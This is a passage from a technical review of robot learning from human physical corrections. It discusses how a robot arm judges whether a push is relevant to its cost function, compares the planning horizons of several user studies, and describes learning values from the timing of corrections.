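4. It converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push was relevant, based on earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
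5. It changes the weights $\theta$ according to
$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\rho\left[\Phi(\text{new path})-\Phi(\text{old path})\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the sum of the features along a path and $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $\rho$ is the probability of relevance after also taking into account how much the features changed. If $\rho=1$, this is the usual update, which has the same form as the coactive learning update but the opposite sign because $\theta$ describes a cost. If $\rho=0$, $\theta$ does not change.

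In a simplified case with $k=2$, a push has a downward and a sideways part, and only the downward part affects height. A push of 3 units down and 0.5 sideways gives

$$\hat\beta=\frac{2}{2(9.25-9)}=4,$$

so it looks like an attempt to lower the cup. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways gives 0.06, because most of the effort did nothing to the height. The formula also penalises force. Doubling the first push to 6 down and 1 sideways reduces $\hat\beta$ to 1, although its direction is the same, so the program may discount people who push hard because they care a lot.

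In a first test, twelve people pushed a seven-joint Jaco arm to correct its motion as it carried a cup. The researchers told them which feature to correct: the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. The researchers then analysed the recorded pushes both with and without that feature in the cost, and counted a push as relevant only when the feature was included. The estimates $\hat\beta$ were significantly higher for relevant pushes and close to zero for irrelevant ones. Relevant pushes varied widely because some people corrected the arm clumsily. People also tended to change several features by accident, so the program estimated $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature.

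In the main study, 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and the cost function either included the feature that needed correcting or left it out, which made four tasks. Each person did every task with both the new method and the usual one, with a practice round and two recorded rounds each time. After each push, a trajectory optimiser replanned the motion with the updated weights.

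Bobu and colleagues showed people the desired trajectory beforehand, so they could measure how far the features of the actual motion were from the desired ones. When the cost lacked the relevant feature, the new method produced motions with features significantly closer to the desired ones. When the cost contained it, the two methods didn't differ significantly, though 12 people are too few to show that the methods are equally good. In the survey, people reported less unintended learning with the new method, meaning fewer changes to parts of the motion that had been fine.

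Participants did not report that the robot completed the task more as they wanted, or understood it better. This makes sense because ignoring a push prevents a new mistake but doesn't fix the old one. An arm whose cost function has no term for the cup's angle will keep holding the cup wrongly until someone adds that term. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extends the check to demonstrations.

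The program can test a single push because the person chose it from a huge range of pushes, most of which would have been inefficient. A comparison has only two answers, and even a rater who cares about something the cost function leaves out will agree with the model about half the time. It therefore takes many comparisons to detect a missing feature.

### How far ahead the studies looked

None of these studies with people tested a planner that looked only a few steps ahead. The table shows how much of the motion the planner covered and how much of it people judged.

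| Study | People and robot | Teaching | Planning horizon N | Viewing length L | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 5 with Baxter, 2 with PR2 | About 5 improvements per task | Whole motion | Whole motion | Satisfaction |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 with Fetch | 1 demonstration, 15 comparisons | None: trained controller | Whole motion | Satisfaction |
| Zhou and Dragan | 1 expert, 90 online judges, robot arm | 15 or 16 comparisons per style | 10 points, the whole motion | The same 10 points | Recognition of the style |
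| Bobu and colleagues | 12 with Jaco | Pushes during the motion | Rest of the motion | Motion up to the push | Distance from the desired motion, satisfaction |

In each case the researchers stopped measuring when the motion ended or soon after, so the consequence span H was in effect the length of the motion. That is probably long enough for carrying a cup to a table, but it may not be for packing groceries, since a smooth movement can leave the eggs where the next heavy item will crush them. Plans and judgments mostly covered the whole motion, so these experiments also couldn't produce the conflict on the delivery robot's two routes, where the ramp lay beyond both the plan and the clip.

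Bobu and colleagues come closest to testing people's forecasts of a robot's motion. Someone who pushes a moving arm has not seen the rest of its path, and may be reacting to where they expect it to go. But the participants in this experiment had already watched the whole faulty trajectory, so they had little to forecast.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

The timing of a person's correction also carries information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns each correction into comparisons between moments. The data come from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could stop the arm and show it a different path. The analysis covers 876 corrections from the first 90 per cent of the planned motion.

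One set of comparisons treats the path after the person's correction as better than the rest of the robot's original plan, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. The other set ranks moments from before the person intervened. One version ranks every moment above the next, assuming the person watched the motion get steadily worse. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes the motion improved up to an unknown peak and then declined. A neural network learns a value for each moment from these pairs.

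Wang and Fitzgerald tested the values on two tasks. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, from a grid of possible goals one centimetre apart. The error is the KL divergence from a target distribution centred on the true goal with a standard deviation of three centimetres. Assigning equal probability to every grid point would score about 2.8. The second task was to predict how many seconds remained before the person would intervene.

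| How the comparisons were made | Error in the goal | Error in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against plan, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path against plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

A distribution of the right width would have an error of 0.07 if its centre were about a centimetre off. How people corrected the arm was thus the best evidence of their goal, and the moments before the correction were the best evidence of its timing. A program that learned one value function from each source did about as well as the best single method on both tests. It performed similarly for people whose corrections it had not trained on, so the values don't seem to depend on individual quirks.

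The accurate goals don't show that the network learned what people value, because it was also trained on the true goals. The timing result has a similar weakness. The value must fall at every step before the correction, so it works much like a countdown, which helps forecast when the correction will come whether or not people's opinion of the motion fell steadily. If the arm moves well for nine seconds and then swerves towards a glass, the steady-decline version still labels the first nine seconds as gradually getting worse.

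The comparisons made after the correction again depend on the person's forecast of the motion. The person saw the motion only until they stopped it, but the program assumes that they preferred their own path to the rest of the plan. If they wrongly expected the arm to hit a glass, the program will learn that the safe continuation was bad.

Wang and Fitzgerald measured predictions but not task outcomes, and they did not use the values to control a robot, which they leave to future work. An engineer who tried this with MPC should probably use the values as a terminal cost, because adding them up at every step could reward the arm for staying in high-value positions.
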